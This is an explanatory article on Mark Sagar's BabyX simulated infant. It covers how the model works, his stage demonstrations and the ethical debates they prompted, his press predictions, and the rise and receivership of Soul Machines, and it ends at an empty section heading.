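# Mark Sagar's public talks and interviews on digital humans and AI

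## Who Mark Sagar is and how BabyX works

Mark Sagar is a New Zealand engineer who makes computer-generated faces that respond to the person in front of them. He won two technical Academy Awards for his film work. He then built BabyX, a computer-generated infant whose face and behaviour run on simplified models of brain systems, and co-founded the company Soul Machines to sell adult characters to businesses. Since 2013 he has shown BabyX on stage and discussed it with journalists and podcast hosts, usually to argue that people will cooperate more easily with AI if it has a face, a body and simulated emotions.

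### From film faces to Soul Machines

Sagar took a PhD in engineering at the University of Auckland, where he worked on virtual surgery, starting with the eye. He then held a postdoctoral fellowship at MIT. He was special projects supervisor at Sony Pictures Imageworks and at Weta Digital, the New Zealand effects studio, and developed technology for the characters in *Spider-Man 2*, *King Kong* and *Avatar*. He won his scientific and engineering Oscars in 2010 and 2011, according to the University of Auckland's *Top award for artificial intelligence work* (2018).

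Sagar's approach to faces in film explains much of his later work. fxguide's *Avatars and Agents* recounts that at Weta he championed the Facial Action Coding System, which describes expressions by the muscle movements that produce them. An animator who works this way treats a smile as a pattern of muscle activity. This naturally raises the question of what drives the muscles, which in a living face is the brain.

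Sagar told the NZ Herald that after seven years at Weta he wanted a change and hoped to combine his interests in the face, the mind, biological modelling and AI. He joined the Auckland Bioengineering Institute in 2011 and set up its Laboratory for Animate Technologies, which had a first version of BabyX ready for the public in 2013. Soul Machines spun out of the university in 2016 with US$7.5 million from investors led by Horizon Ventures. Sagar resigned from its board in June 2024 and stepped down as chief scientific officer at about the same time (Keall, *Founders out Greg Cross and Mark Sagar out, new investor in*). The company went into receivership in February 2026 (Hunter, 2026, *Soul Machines in receivership*).

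Soul Machines sold digital humans, which are animated, human-looking characters that see, hear and respond in real time. Sagar also calls them "digital people". Some were digital twins, made to look and sound like a particular living person, and these were the company's celebrity business. A digital human's words and face can come from different software. Keall noted that by 2024 several of the company's characters ran on GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's language models, which are AI systems trained on text to predict and produce language. Silverton Consulting's *SIGGRAPH 2024 Keynote* (2024), an attendee's write-up of one of Sagar's talks, said it was unclear how much of BabyX went into the commercial characters, although the attendee saw similar emotional expression in both. Sagar's explanations of how BabyX learns therefore don't necessarily apply to a bank's virtual assistant.

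### A nervous system in software

*Creating Connection with Autonomous Facial Animation* (Sagar, Seymour and Henderson, 2016) gives the fullest account of how BabyX works. It appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing society's magazine. The website fxguide has an enthusiastic and helpful plain-language walkthrough of BabyX, but it isn't an independent check because Mike Seymour also writes for the site.

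Sagar chose to model a baby mostly to keep things simple, he said in an undated interview with IEEE EMBS, the engineering society for medicine and biology. An adult model would need a lifetime of experience, and adults mask what they feel. An infant lets the modeller start where social learning begins. He based BabyX's appearance on scans of his own daughter, taken while she slept.

Sagar animates BabyX with what he calls a virtual nervous system, a set of linked software models of the brain, senses and muscles. His team builds it in Brain Language, their own modelling framework, which provides a library of modules and the connectors to link them. Each module updates in small time steps. The simplest kind is a leaky integrator, which adds up its input while steadily losing what it has stored. Its textbook form is τ · dv/dt = −v + I, where v is the unit's activity, I is its input, and τ sets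 how slowly the activity decays. A brief input therefore leaves a trace that outlasts it, which can help a network connect a movement with a reaction that comes half a second later. Other modules imitate spiking neurons or sort similar inputs into neighbouring places on a map. Any variable in any module can drive any part of the animation, so a change in a simulated chemical can directly change the width of a pupil.

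BabyX takes its input from an ordinary webcam and microphone, with a keyboard or touchscreen substituting for touch. Sights and sounds compete inside models of two midbrain structures, the superior and inferior colliculus, and the winner determines where the eyes move. A small region of the camera image follows the gaze and serves as a virtual fovea, the sharp centre of vision. BabyX therefore can't learn anything from the caregiver's face while it is looking elsewhere.

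BabyX sends its processed input to a set of small networks named after parts of the brain. The basal ganglia model selects actions. The amygdala and hippocampus models are "Hebbian associators", networks that strengthen the link between two units when both are active together. The hypothalamus model releases virtual hormones, and the cortex model is a collection of more general learning networks. The team can replace any of these networks with a better version, and they compare the arrangement to Lego.

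**Simulated chemicals.** Virtual dopamine does the most work here. It affects movement, blink rate and pupil size, and it also changes how fast the networks learn. Sagar described the chain to IEEE EMBS: the system picks up an excited tone of voice or a pleased expression, the dopamine level changes, and with it the learning rate. The textbook rule for a Hebbian link makes the effect easy to see. The change in the link's strength is Δw = η · x · y, where x and y are the activities of the two units and η is the learning rate. If a caregiver's praise doubles η, the same experience leaves twice the mark. (BabyX's own rules may well be more elaborate than this.)

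Rising stress lowers the threshold for triggering the circuit that makes BabyX cry. If the demonstrator walks away, this can set off a cascade of virtual stress hormones, depending on BabyX's level of virtual oxytocin. Live audiences find this surprisingly hard to watch. The researchers can also set the chemical levels by hand to give BabyX a different temperament or imitate the effects of Parkinson's disease.

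Sagar, Seymour and Henderson define BabyX's emotions as "coordinated brain-body states" that alter the activity of other circuits, for instance by making perception more sensitive. This functional definition leaves open whether BabyX feels anything.

**Muscles and face.** In BabyX, everything feeds into a model of the facial nucleus, the cluster of brainstem cells that controls the facial muscles. In people, emotional and deliberate expressions seem to reach the nucleus by separate routes, which is why some stroke patients cannot smile evenly on request yet smile normally at a joke. BabyX copies this division, with crying built in and imitated expressions learned. The simulated nucleus activates simulated muscles, which pull on a face that the team modelled from MRI scans, with layers of fat, muscle and connective tissue. The team computed in advance how the flesh deforms under many combinations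 of muscle activity, presumably because the full calculation is too slow for conversation. The software blends these results as the face moves.

The detail is meant to avoid the uncanny valley, the unease viewers tend to feel at a figure that looks almost but not quite human. A common cause is a mouth that moves while the cheeks around it stay still. In BabyX, one muscle signal shifts all the neighbouring skin. According to fxguide, the aim was to create a figure people enjoy being with, not one that would pass for film of a real baby.

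### How it learns: imitation, Pong and the piano

Sagar, Seymour and Henderson wanted BabyX's imitation to emerge from learning. This takes longer than programming it directly, since a few lines of code could send a recognised smile straight to the face. BabyX's networks are spontaneously active, so its face makes random movements, the equivalent of babbling. When BabyX happens to pucker its lips, the caregiver puckers back, as people do with babies. The network receives the sight of a similar expression shortly after its own motor signal, and dopamine helps it link the two. After enough repetitions, the link also works in reverse, so BabyX puckers when the caregiver puckers first. Praise at that point releases more dopamine and strengthens the link further.

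In this account, the infant learns to associate a muscle pattern with a picture. It doesn't need a theory of mind, an understanding of what another being thinks, wants and feels. But the account suggests that feedback from an imitated expression to the emotional circuits might serve as a basis for "virtual empathy".

The team tried the same principle on the video game Pong, wiring BabyX's motor neurons to the bat and laying the game's picture over the camera input. Random movement sometimes sent the bat into the ball, which produced a reward. The reward linked the current movement to the ball's path, until the bat began to move before the ball arrived. A person watching could also raise BabyX's virtual dopamine by cheering it on, with no change to the model. The team calls these examples basic.

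The virtual piano is a later and friendlier example, and it involves nearly every part of the system. By September 2017 it was familiar enough for Bloomberg to put it in the headline of Ashlee Vance's profile of Sagar.

1. BabyX's hand comes down on a key. The key press sends back two signals at almost the same moment, a sound and a touch.
2. The response to this event raises the level of simulated dopamine.
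3. The higher dopamine speeds up learning, so the networks quickly strengthen the connection between the arm movement, the feel of the key and the note. In terms of the rule above, η has gone up.
4. With repetition the response fades. Dopamine falls back, learning slows, and another press of the same key changes very little.
5. Other sights and sounds now win the competition for attention, and BabyX turns away from the piano.

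Someone watching BabyX would say that it was curious, enjoyed the piano and got bored. That would be a fair description of a real infant, and Sagar's work raises the question of whether it is also fair for BabyX. The mechanism is simple, because the behaviour comes from the rise and fall of one quantity that controls how much the networks change. Nobody has to program BabyX to stop playing after a set number of notes.

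The example also shows why Sagar insists on embodiment, the idea that intelligence depends on having a body, real or simulated, that senses and acts. Without the hand there would be no key press, and so no pair of signals to connect. He told IEEE EMBS that real babies learn this way too, by making seemingly random movements, seeing their hands move, and gradually discovering what their muscles do.

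### How much of a brain is it?

BabyX resembles a human brain much less than its pictures suggest. Its displays show each circuit in its correct anatomical place in a transparent head, lighting up as it works, and a viewer could easily take this as evidence that the circuit resembles the real thing. fxguide comes close to that reading when it claims a "direct correlation" between BabyX's structure and that of a human brain. Sagar has been more careful. In the IEEE EMBS interview, he said his team was building "toy models" of each part, in the simplest form that was still arguably biological, to explore how the parts fit together and affect one another. The 2016 article calls the models sparse and the whole a "large functioning sketch". A module labelled "amygdala" does one job that neuroscientists attribute to the amygdala, but otherwise resembles it little.

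This is a reasonable way to study how systems interact, but it makes BabyX difficult to test. A lifelike result doesn't show that the parts are right, since quite different parts might produce the same smile. Sagar, Seymour and Henderson planned to begin by comparing how parents respond to BabyX with how they respond to their own or another child, and mentioned artificial lesions as a possible check on the circuits themselves. The research with caregivers did go ahead. According to Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Digital infant in world first psychology research*, Henderson and the research fellow Florian Bednarski set out to recruit 80 caregivers of children aged 12 to 36 months to play puzzles and other games with BabyX. They used a virtual infant because researchers can alter its behaviour exactly as they like, which they can't do with a real one. Researchers can learn a lot about caregivers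 from such a study, but rather little about whether BabyX's simplified amygdala is a good model of a real one.

### The public appearances

Records of Sagar's appearances vary widely. TEDxAuckland put a video on YouTube, and Futurist Gerd's *BabyX at TEDxAuckland 2013* preserves its description. The Hong Kong robotics talk is known from a newspaper profile, Chan's *Animation expert wants to create computer systems that can think and feel*. SIGGRAPH, the main computer graphics conference, has an archive entry for the 2015 demonstration by Sagar, Bullivant and colleagues (2015), *BabyX*, and lists his 2019 panel in *Mark Sagar*. Computer Graphics World's *SIGGRAPH 2024* (2024) announced the keynote. The written interviews include Lee's *An Interview with Dr. Mark Sagar* and Thought Economics' *Dr. Mark Sagar*, and Soul Machines' news page gives the dates of two more conversations from 2023.

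| Date | Venue | Form | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | TEDxAuckland | Live demonstration | Recording |
| 2014 | IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation, Hong Kong | Conference presentation | Mention in the profile by Chan |
| August 2015 | SIGGRAPH, Los Angeles | Live demonstration | Archive notice and written accounts |
| Undated, probably about 2016 | IEEE EMBS | Interview | Transcript |
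| September 2017 | Bloomberg | Press profile | Article |
| 2019 | SIGGRAPH, "FACS at 40" | Panel | Notice |
| 2022 or later | Interview with Lee | Written interview | Transcript |
| Undated | Thought Economics | Written interview | Transcript |
| 27 October 2023 | *Technically Human*, with Deb Donig | Podcast interview | Recording |
| 10 November 2023 | Techopedia, with Tim Keary | Press interview | Article |
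| 29 July 2024 | SIGGRAPH, Denver | Keynote | Notice and a summary by Silverton Consulting |

Long interviews are the best guide to what Sagar thinks, because he can define his terms and the interviewer can press him on them. In a demonstration, he shows what he trusts the system to do in front of strangers and which of its abilities he most wants them to notice, but he has little time to qualify his claims. Profile writers add an outsider's judgement and cut his answers to fit a story.

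## BabyX demonstrated on stage, from TEDx to SIGGRAPH

Sagar introduced BabyX to the public at TEDxAuckland in 2013. The video description reposted by Futurist Gerd calls the people there the first in the world to interact with it. (A later recruitment notice from the University of Auckland dates the unveiling to 2017, which is four years too late.)

Sagar told the NZ Herald he hoped the audience would be able to look inside the baby's computer brain and watch outside influences change its emotional state. He called BabyX a small first step towards AI that learns as humans do, and said the baby was a metaphor for starting with very basic behaviour. His team wanted that behaviour to be believable enough "that you really feel like you're interacting with a living system". That depends on how people respond as well as on the software, so a stage is a reasonable place to test it. But he also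 said that BabyX was "basically experiencing the world just like we do", which no demonstration could show.

By August 2014 BabyX had learned some words. RNZ's *Virtual baby says her first words* (2014) describes a university video in which BabyX reads words that someone holds up, names pictures, and smiles and giggles when praised. Sagar stressed that it was "not pre-trained" and learned from whatever people showed it.

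### Abandonment and dopamine in Christchurch

An organiser of TEDxChristchurch gave the fullest account of a BabyX demonstration in MediaPost's *Mark Sagar, Andy Serkis Prompt Questions About Ethics Of Virtual Reality*, written two weeks after the event. The talk took place in late 2014. *TEDxChristchurch* (2014), an attendee's post about another speaker, is dated 1 November.

Sagar had BabyX on the big screen. He told the audience he was going to step over to where "she can't see me", and walked to the side of the stage. "Now it's like I've abandoned her," he said. BabyX looked around and its face grew worried. After a few moments its eyes filled with tears, and 700 people let out an "Awww!" Sagar jumped back into view, called BabyX "darling" and told it everything was OK. It calmed down.

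Sagar had only moved out of the camera's view. According to his team, BabyX's virtual stress rises in response and triggers its crying circuit.

Then he told the crowd he could also check what happened if he increased BabyX's dopamine. "This is like giving the baby cocaine," he said. BabyX blinked rapidly and its pupils dilated. The organiser heard an uneasy murmur in the room.

I think it matters that the two reactions were different.

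Every parent steps away from a baby at times, and when Sagar did, the audience could feel sympathy for BabyX and then see Sagar come back. But when he turned up the dopamine, he was altering the baby's brain to see what would happen. The word "cocaine" probably also strengthened the audience's reaction a good deal. Cocaine does raise dopamine levels in a real brain, but BabyX's pupils widened because the team had linked them to the dopamine variable. If Sagar had called it a small adjustment to the learning rate, the audience might not have reacted to the same blinking.

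Many attendees were uncomfortable with how Sagar treated BabyX, and the organiser asked whether it is acceptable to abandon or drug a baby "just because she isn't real". The article then raises the broader question of what people may do to virtual people. The organiser thought someone would almost certainly use the technology for pornography, and asked who would consent, who would get paid, and what the age of consent would be for a virtual performer.

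The worries about payment and consent concern the living people whose faces and performances go into a digital character, so they arise even if the character feels nothing. BabyX is modelled on Sagar's daughter Francesca. He told IEEE EMBS that when he showed her BabyX recognising words she couldn't yet read, she went completely quiet and was "deeply challenged by it". It is less clear what the unease about abandonment depends on. If BabyX can't suffer, Sagar wronged nobody by walking away from it, though someone might still dislike the idea of people getting used to ignoring a crying baby. The organiser didn't offer an answer but thought people had to start looking for one.

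### SIGGRAPH 2015 and the uncanny valley

Sagar demonstrated BabyX to computer graphics professionals at SIGGRAPH in August 2015. It read simple words and got upset when he left its view, much as it had in Christchurch. He also showed the audience how the system worked. Sagar and colleagues had designed it so that a presenter could display the live state of the model, either as graphs or as activity on a map of the brain.

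Then Sagar offered to demonstrate the pain response. fxguide describes the audience's reaction as "bordering on horror". A moment later the audience noticed its own reaction and laughed. Sagar laughed too, BabyX's sensors picked this up, and it became "happier" and smiled, which amused the audience even more. *Creating Connection with Autonomous Facial Animation* treats this as evidence that spectators had become part of the feedback loop. It also mentions possible ethical implications and calls for more research into such strong reactions. Seymour contributed to both accounts and Sagar to one, so both come from people close to the project, and neither measures the audience's reaction.

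They do agree that nobody in the hall believed the baby was real. Sagar told IEEE EMBS that people at his demonstrations generally know they are looking at an artificial model, because he has just explained how his team built it, but they still get upset when it cries and feel relieved when he comforts it. He thought the emotional connection was "almost sacred in some way" and independent of what people know about the technology. That description seems right, since people also cry at films even though they know the deaths are acted.

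Sagar credited Seymour with a phrase for this effect, "flooding the uncanny valley with emotion". In the theory that the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970, the valley is a sharp dip in people's liking for nearly real figures, and movement deepens it. By that theory, a moving, nearly real baby should be about as unpleasant as a figure can get. The metaphor suggests that the valley is still there but that an emotional exchange fills it, so viewers overlook the flaws.

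In 2017, Seymour, Riemer and Kay set out a testable version of this idea in *Interactive Realistic Digital Avatars*. They argued that earlier studies had used still images or recorded clips, so participants had judged faces without interacting with them. They suggested that interaction is a separate dimension from appearance. When a digital face responds to a person's expression with a matching one, it may prompt empathy, which may change how the person processes the face. They proposed an experiment in which a hidden operator would control the digital faces, so that weak conversational software couldn't spoil the result. Each participant would interact with three versions that varied in realism, including a cartoon, to separate the effect of interaction from that of appearance. At that stage they had a hypothesis, a design and what they called "anecdotal evidence".

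The hypothesis doesn't quite fit the stage shows, however. Sagar was interacting with BabyX, while the 700 people in Christchurch were mostly watching. Perhaps they took part through him, as the 2016 article proposes, or perhaps a crying baby's face is just very hard to ignore. Showing one audience the live system and another a recording of the same scene would help decide between these explanations.

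The flooding also doesn't work on everyone. In VentureBeat's *Why Soul Machines made an AI baby*, Sagar estimated that 10 or 15 percent of people respond to BabyX with "that's creepy". This is a rough figure from the person giving the demonstrations, but it helps correct fxguide's claim that BabyX causes laughter and delight rather than "being creepy".

### The 2024 keynote

Sagar returned to SIGGRAPH on 29 July 2024 to give the opening keynote in Denver, "Beyond the Illusion of Life". The body was one of the conference's main themes. Andres Burbano, the conference chair, told Computer Graphics World that Sagar had changed the film industry and was now affecting how people interact with AI in real time. SIGGRAPH had previewed the talk in February as an exploration of digital characters.

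In the abstract for *SIGGRAPH 2024 Opening Session & Keynote Speaker*, Sagar (2024) started from the animator's traditional aim of convincing an audience that a character has its own thoughts and feelings. He then asked whether an interactive character could actually "think", "feel" and act with volition (the quotation marks are his), and what it is to do those things. In 2013 he had told a newspaper that BabyX experienced the world as people do, but here he treated experience as an open question. He strongly linked a character's inner life to its body, and presented BabyX as possible groundwork for "human-like cooperation with future artificial intelligence".

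The main source for what Sagar said on the day is one attendee's notes, by Silverton Consulting. According to the notes, the theme was that AI needs a body to achieve a true breakthrough. People evolved to deal with other people, so they do this faster and better than they deal with machines or chatbots. An AI without a body would remain cut off from human life and would always be harder to work with than a person.

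This argument about users could be correct even if the body did nothing for the machine's own intelligence, because a face would still help people follow what the machine was attending to. The abstract's link between body and inner life is a different and more ambitious claim, that a mind is built out of sensing and acting. An audience's emotional response is some evidence for the argument about users but almost none for the claim about minds. The idea that AI needs a body to become capable also looks doubtful by now, since language models have become much more capable without one.

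The attendee also learned that BabyX's long-term memory is deliberately temporary and limited. Sagar mentioned ethical issues with making it permanent, but the notes don't list them. One possible issue is that BabyX would remember being abandoned in front of hundreds of people, and somebody might feel bad about erasing a history that grew with each show. Another is that it would retain what it had learned about the people it met. It is unclear whether Sagar had either in mind.

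He had faced a similar question ten years earlier, when RNZ raised the possibility of BabyX growing older or having its learning limited. He said he was "really not sure" and that there was still a great deal to explore at its present stage. His answer was practical, but by 2024 he saw an ethical side to the question.

The attendee was relieved that nobody would meet a "TeenX", but doubted that Sagar's restraint would stop others. In the notes, the attendee also imagined training such a system for twenty years until it reached human-level intelligence. That extrapolation is the attendee's own, and the demonstrations give it little support. BabyX's memory is temporary, so a demonstration can show that it learns something in a few minutes, but not that its learning would build up over years.

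### What a controlled study adds

The Christchurch audience would probably also have said "Awww!" to a much simpler baby with the same face, programmed only to play a crying animation if its camera detected nobody for five seconds. BabyX doesn't work like that, but the audience couldn't have told the difference from the crying alone. Their reaction is good evidence about the face and about themselves, but it provides very little evidence about the virtual nervous system behind the face and none about whether BabyX feels distress.

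*Infants in Control*, an eye-tracking study of babies aged 6 to 10 months, cautions that similar gaze behaviour in infants and adults needn't correspond to the same underlying experience. Behaviour is surely an even weaker guide to experience in a simulation designed to look like a baby.

The reading demonstrations have a similar weakness. The team trains BabyX to associate certain images with sounds. When the presenter holds up a "First Words Book" and a picture matches strongly enough, BabyX says the word, such as "sheep" for a picture of a sheep. The audience can't tell how many examples the training took, or whether BabyX would recognize a sheep drawn by a spectator. Letting spectators bring their own pictures would better test how well the learning generalizes.

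BabyX has also long been used away from the conference stage. In *Baby X*, the curator Lawler-Dormer describes it as both a model for neuroscientific research and, at times, an art installation. Psychologists at the University of Auckland now use it as a research instrument. While Sagar's demonstrations show how BabyX responds to changes in an adult's behaviour, Annette Henderson and Florian Bednarski study how adults respond when BabyX's behaviour changes.

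Henderson explained in the University of Auckland's recruitment notice that decades of research have shown that babies respond to very subtle changes in where caregivers look and how they speak. Much less is known about how babies influence caregivers, because a researcher can't tell a baby to smile less. RNZ's *BabyX at the centre of groundbreaking research* (2024) adds that some of this work would be both impossible and unethical with real participants.

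The researchers hoped to recruit 80 caregivers and planned to record their play sessions. According to the University of Auckland's *Current Studies*, the practical goal is targeted interventions that would make caregivers more responsive. Sagar is on the team, and the Marsden Fund, a New Zealand research fund, supports the project.

In May 2025, Henderson (2025) presented the initial studies in *Uncovering How Infants' Communicative Signals Shape Caregivers' Responsiveness with Baby-X* at the Association for Psychological Science convention in Washington. The next day Bednarski (2025), in *Modulating Joint Coordinated Engagement Between Caregivers and an AI-Driven Simulation*, reported that caregivers adjust their behaviour to the simulation's communicative cues. Bednarski, Henderson and Sagar (2025) presented the same result in a poster with the same title. The abstracts don't give the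 sample size, the effect size or the cues the team varied, and no full paper seems to have followed yet.

If the result holds up, it is more informative than a gasp from 700 people, because it links a change in adults' behavior to a change in BabyX's. It still wouldn't show that adults treat BabyX as they treat a child. To show that, the team would need to run the comparison that Sagar, Seymour and Henderson proposed in 2016, in which the same parents play with BabyX and with a real infant.

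## Press profiles, predictions and what followed

Journalists who profiled Sagar saw much the same demonstrations as his audiences, but they could also ask other scientists about them, as Ashlee Vance did for a September 2017 profile in Bloomberg Businessweek. Soul Machines was then about a year old, and Sagar and his co-founder, Greg Cross, had yet to deliver most of what they had promised.

### The Bloomberg profile and its critics

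Sagar told Vance that he was aiming for a computational model of consciousness. This could mean a program that reproduces what consciousness does in people, such as directing attention and tying memories to feelings, without any claim that the program feels anything. It could also mean a program that is itself conscious. Success at the first wouldn't automatically achieve the second, just as a model of a storm doesn't produce real rain. But a model of a calculator really does add, and if consciousness is more like adding than like rain, a good enough model of it would be conscious.

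Sagar later told Lee that nobody knows whether a purely computational consciousness is possible, and that anyone who tries to model memory, emotion or goals soon discovers a "complete lack of knowledge" about them. That is a decent defence of the project, since researchers could learn a lot from a model of consciousness even if the model turned out not to be conscious.

Sagar also hoped that machines would be less dangerous if people taught them to cooperate. Gary Lynch, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Irvine, saw a problem with this, because a conscious baby would do as it pleased. BabyX is manageable partly because it is so simple, and because the researchers can always reset its chemistry. The closer Sagar came to a baby with a will of its own, the less he could count on it to cooperate. Most children turn out all right even though they do as they please too, but they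 start with human instincts and spend years being smaller than the people around them. It isn't obvious that either would be true of a machine.

Sagar also had to answer a comparison with Frankenstein. In Mary Shelley's novel, the creature turns violent after its maker abandons it and other people drive it away, so a reader could take the book as an argument for raising machines among people.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that people who build a human-looking system have a duty to be clear about its limits. A realistic face makes this harder, because people tend to assume that a system understands a good deal when its eyes follow them and it smiles at the right moment.

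Sagar had a partial answer to this. A few months earlier, McGee (2017), in *The man who built a virtual nervous system*, had quoted him on the value of a feedback loop between user and computer. If the avatar isn't understanding, he said, "it can express that". A puzzled frown would be a quick and honest way to show this, but the software first has to detect that it has misunderstood. When it fails to, the avatar gives the user a wrong answer while looking reassuring.

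Vance remarked that Sagar spoke as if BabyX already did what he hoped it would do. Sagar did the same in other interviews. In May 2017 he told McGee that the Australian government "is taking away the boring, painful things" by letting a virtual assistant called Nadia handle repeated questions, although Nadia wasn't yet open to the public and had no release date. Many inventors talk this way about unfinished work, but Sagar knew the difference, because he called BabyX's components toy models when he spoke to an engineering society. Readers of a business magazine or a news site, who most needed that description, were less likely to come across it.

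### Robots within ten years

McGee's interview, which CNBC published on 21 May 2017, opens with a forecast that McGee attributes to Sagar in paraphrase: "In ten years artificially intelligent robots will be living and working with us." McGee later gives a more specific version, that within a decade people would be interacting with lifelike, emotionally responsive robots much like those in *Westworld*, the HBO series about a theme park full of androids that pass for human.

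McGee's direct quotes from Sagar about robots all describe obstacles. Sagar said that robotics was "not really at the level of control that's required" and would have to catch up with AI. His team could produce a smirk or a blink on a screen fairly easily, while a robot would need new materials to do the same and would cost far more. He said that building a robotic owl would take about half a year.

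This caution mostly disappeared as other outlets picked up the story. Eleven days later, *Westworld-style robots will 'be in our homes' within ten years* (Murphy, 2017) told readers of The Sun and Fox News that robots that "think and feel emotions like humans" would be in "our living rooms by 2027". McGee had used the word "feel" only of BabyX, and in quotation marks. Murphy kept the quotation marks for BabyX but omitted them for the robots. The article kept the point that robotics lagged behind, but placed it near the end. Three years earlier, the headline of Chan's profile had said only that Sagar wanted to create computer systems that could think and feel.

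The forecast's deadline is May 2027, about five months away as of December 2026. Read loosely, it was already true when Sagar made it, since people had robot vacuum cleaners at home and worked beside robots in warehouses. The *Westworld* version is a better test, and it looks very likely to fail. Companies now sell humanoid robots, but they have mostly worked on walking and handling objects, and many of the robots have a blank panel where Sagar would have put a face. People do talk to AI every day, but through phones and computers rather than robots.

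Sagar was right that robot bodies would be the slow part, but his suggestion that the AI was ready for them was less accurate, as Nadia soon showed.

Sagar made a second prediction in the same interview. He said that in about five years his system could be used to power virtual reality games in which the characters "start to have a life of their own". This prediction was safer because he described only a possible use and didn't predict whether anybody would buy the games.

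### Nadia

Australia's National Disability Insurance Agency runs a scheme that pays for disabled people's support. In 2017 it was receiving about 8,000 calls a week, and it wanted Nadia, a digital human voiced by the actress Cate Blanchett, to take some of them. Startup Daily described an ambitious schedule in which the first version would answer general questions about the scheme, the second would deal with a person's own plan, and the third, due before the end of 2017, would help with complex transactions.

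The Guardian listed Soul Machines as a contributor, along with the video company FaceMe, IBM's Watson system, the University of the Sunshine Coast, two government bodies and people living with disabilities.

Sagar explained that once Nadia had a text answer, the avatar engine turned it into speech using recordings of Blanchett and animated the face to match the words. The face also had to match an emotion that the agency had "seeded" for each answer in advance. BabyX's expressions are supposed to arise from the simulation itself, whereas Nadia looked sympathetic because somebody at the agency had decided that the answer called for sympathy. This has little to do with a virtual nervous system, but it is arguably the better design for a public service, since officials presumably want to know in advance how their assistant will deliver bad news.

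The schedule slipped almost at once. The agency launched Nadia with much publicity in February 2017, but iTnews' *No launch date in sight for govt's Nadia virtual assistant* reported that by June it was saying the assistant needed "a lot more testing". Knaus (2017) recounts in *NDIA denies Cate Blanchett-voiced 'Nadia' virtual assistant is in doubt* that the agency had to deny reports in September, two weeks after Vance's profile came out, that the project had stalled. Those reports blamed officials' nervousness after two other government computing failures, the collapse of the online census and the "robo-debt" scandal over automated welfare debts. Later that year the agency told a Senate committee that work had in fact stopped for several months during a review of the whole scheme. iTnews' *Slow start for Nadia bot as govt pushes trials into next year* added that trials were unlikely before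 2018.

In December 2018 Nadia was still "temporarily postponed", and the agency wouldn't say whether the trials had taken place. According to iTnews' *NDIS' great bot hope Nadia takes more time off for stress leave*, the agency now blamed the delay on its own processes, which it had to reform before anyone could teach them to Nadia, and on speech recognition, which was "still maturing". The second reason is easy to believe, because many of the people Nadia was meant to help have speech that the software of 2018 would have handled badly.

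Marie Johnson, who led the project, gave a very different account in her book. In a sympathetic review on Johnson's own website, *Nadia Book Review by Dr Jerry Fishenden (UK)*, Fishenden repeats the charge that "bigoted bureaucrats" killed Nadia off and praises the way disabled people helped to design it. The explanations are compatible, since a nervous agency could easily have seized on a real technical weakness. Nobody in the dispute seems to have argued that disabled people tried Nadia and disliked talking to a face, the objection that would have counted against Sagar.

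### Faces for banks, airlines and a pop star

Two large companies also tried characters from Soul Machines. The bank ANZ introduced a digital assistant named Jamie in 2018 and stopped offering it to customers in early 2022. Air New Zealand's Sophie debuted at an event in Los Angeles, but the airline settled on Oscar, a cartoonish chatbot it had developed itself. Tim Warren, the founder of the chatbot company Ambit, told Keall that Oscar was a functional product "designed to give answers quickly and clearly", and that many customers wanted "something cheap and commoditised". Warren sold a competing kind of product, so this is partly a sales pitch, but the airline's choice supports his claim.

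In an episode of the 2019 YouTube series *The Age of A.I.*, Sagar met the musician will.i.am to make a digital twin of him. Sagar told Lee that the company's team scans the real person to make such twins. The team was also using photographs 40 to 50 years old to make a younger version of somebody he wouldn't name. For characters that weren't based on anyone, the team mixed features from what he described as "almost like a gene pool of digital faces".

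Commercial digital humans such as Jamie and a digital will.i.am did not have the same type of mind as BabyX, though a viewer who had seen BabyX cry before meeting them might well have assumed they did. Near the end of the interview with Lee, in 2022 or later, Sagar said that the commercial digital humans "don't have all the complicated intelligence of the other ones we've built", because the two were "very different at the moment". He expected to merge their features over time.

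Sagar made this important admission in passing, in an interview that few of the company's customers can have read. It fits how he had described the products from the start. In 2017 he told McGee that clients could plug an avatar into IBM Watson or Microsoft's Cortana, "putting a face on a chatbot". A Soul Machines sales sheet, apparently from March 2024, offers much the same arrangement with newer software, letting clients connect a character to their own language model or to GPT. The words already came from other companies' software in Sagar's 2017 description, and what Soul Machines supplied itself was mainly the face and the way it responded. But B2B News' *The numbers that should have triggered the alarm* presents the late reliance on ChatGPT as a humiliating retreat from proprietary AI.

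### The rise and receivership of Soul Machines

After its first funding round in 2016, the company raised US$7 million in 2018 in a round led by Mercedes-Benz, US$40 million in early 2020 and US$70 million in early 2022. By 2024 it had raised more than US$135 million in total.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made conversational AI cheap, which is the usual explanation for what happened next and surely part of the answer. Mark Clare, of the investment firm Clare Capital, told Keall that bigger companies had turned products like this into commodities, and Cross himself spoke of a "challenging time" for the sector. But ANZ had already retired Jamie in early 2022, and Rotherham (2022), in *Soul Machines laying off staff as US investment tightens*, reported the first job cuts that July. The company had raised US$70 million only months before those cuts, so it probably already had a problem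 with its costs or its sales.

An unsigned B2B News summary of other outlets' reporting gives figures that suggest the costs were severe. A British filing showed $12.3 million in cash in March 2023 and net outflows of $38.1 million over the year. At that rate, the cash would have lasted about four months. Headcount fell from 253 in July 2023 to 70 a year later.

Cross stepped down as chief executive in September 2023, and he and Sagar both left the board in June 2024. Neither man gave a reason. Keall's article on their exit says that Sagar stopped being chief scientific officer "last month". The article cites a shareholder list released on 22 July 2024, so it dates from late July or August, and Sagar left the job in June or July. He had already left the board of the company, which he founded to sell digital bodies for AI, when he told the SIGGRAPH audience on 29 July that AI needs a body.

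Soul Machines continued under new owners. On 1 July 2024 it issued enough new shares to triple the total, and the investor Bartok became the largest shareholder. The company now also sold to the public, offering assistants for learning Spanish, planning a trip or getting help with homework. A basic plan cost US$12.99 a month for 40 minutes of conversation, and the top plan cost US$2,700 for 10,000 minutes. That comes to between US$16 and US$20 an hour, enough to hire a person in many places. This is expensive for homework help, since a student can type the same question into a free chatbot.

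On 5 February 2026, Leon Bowker and Luke Norman of the accounting firm KPMG took over as receivers of Soul Machines, which had 45 staff left. Hunter reported that they were looking for buyers. The receivers' first report put the company's debts at more than $19.5 million, presumably in New Zealand dollars, according to NBR's *Soul Machines owes $19.5m in receivership* (2026). No sale seems to have been announced since.

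### What the failure says about the ideas

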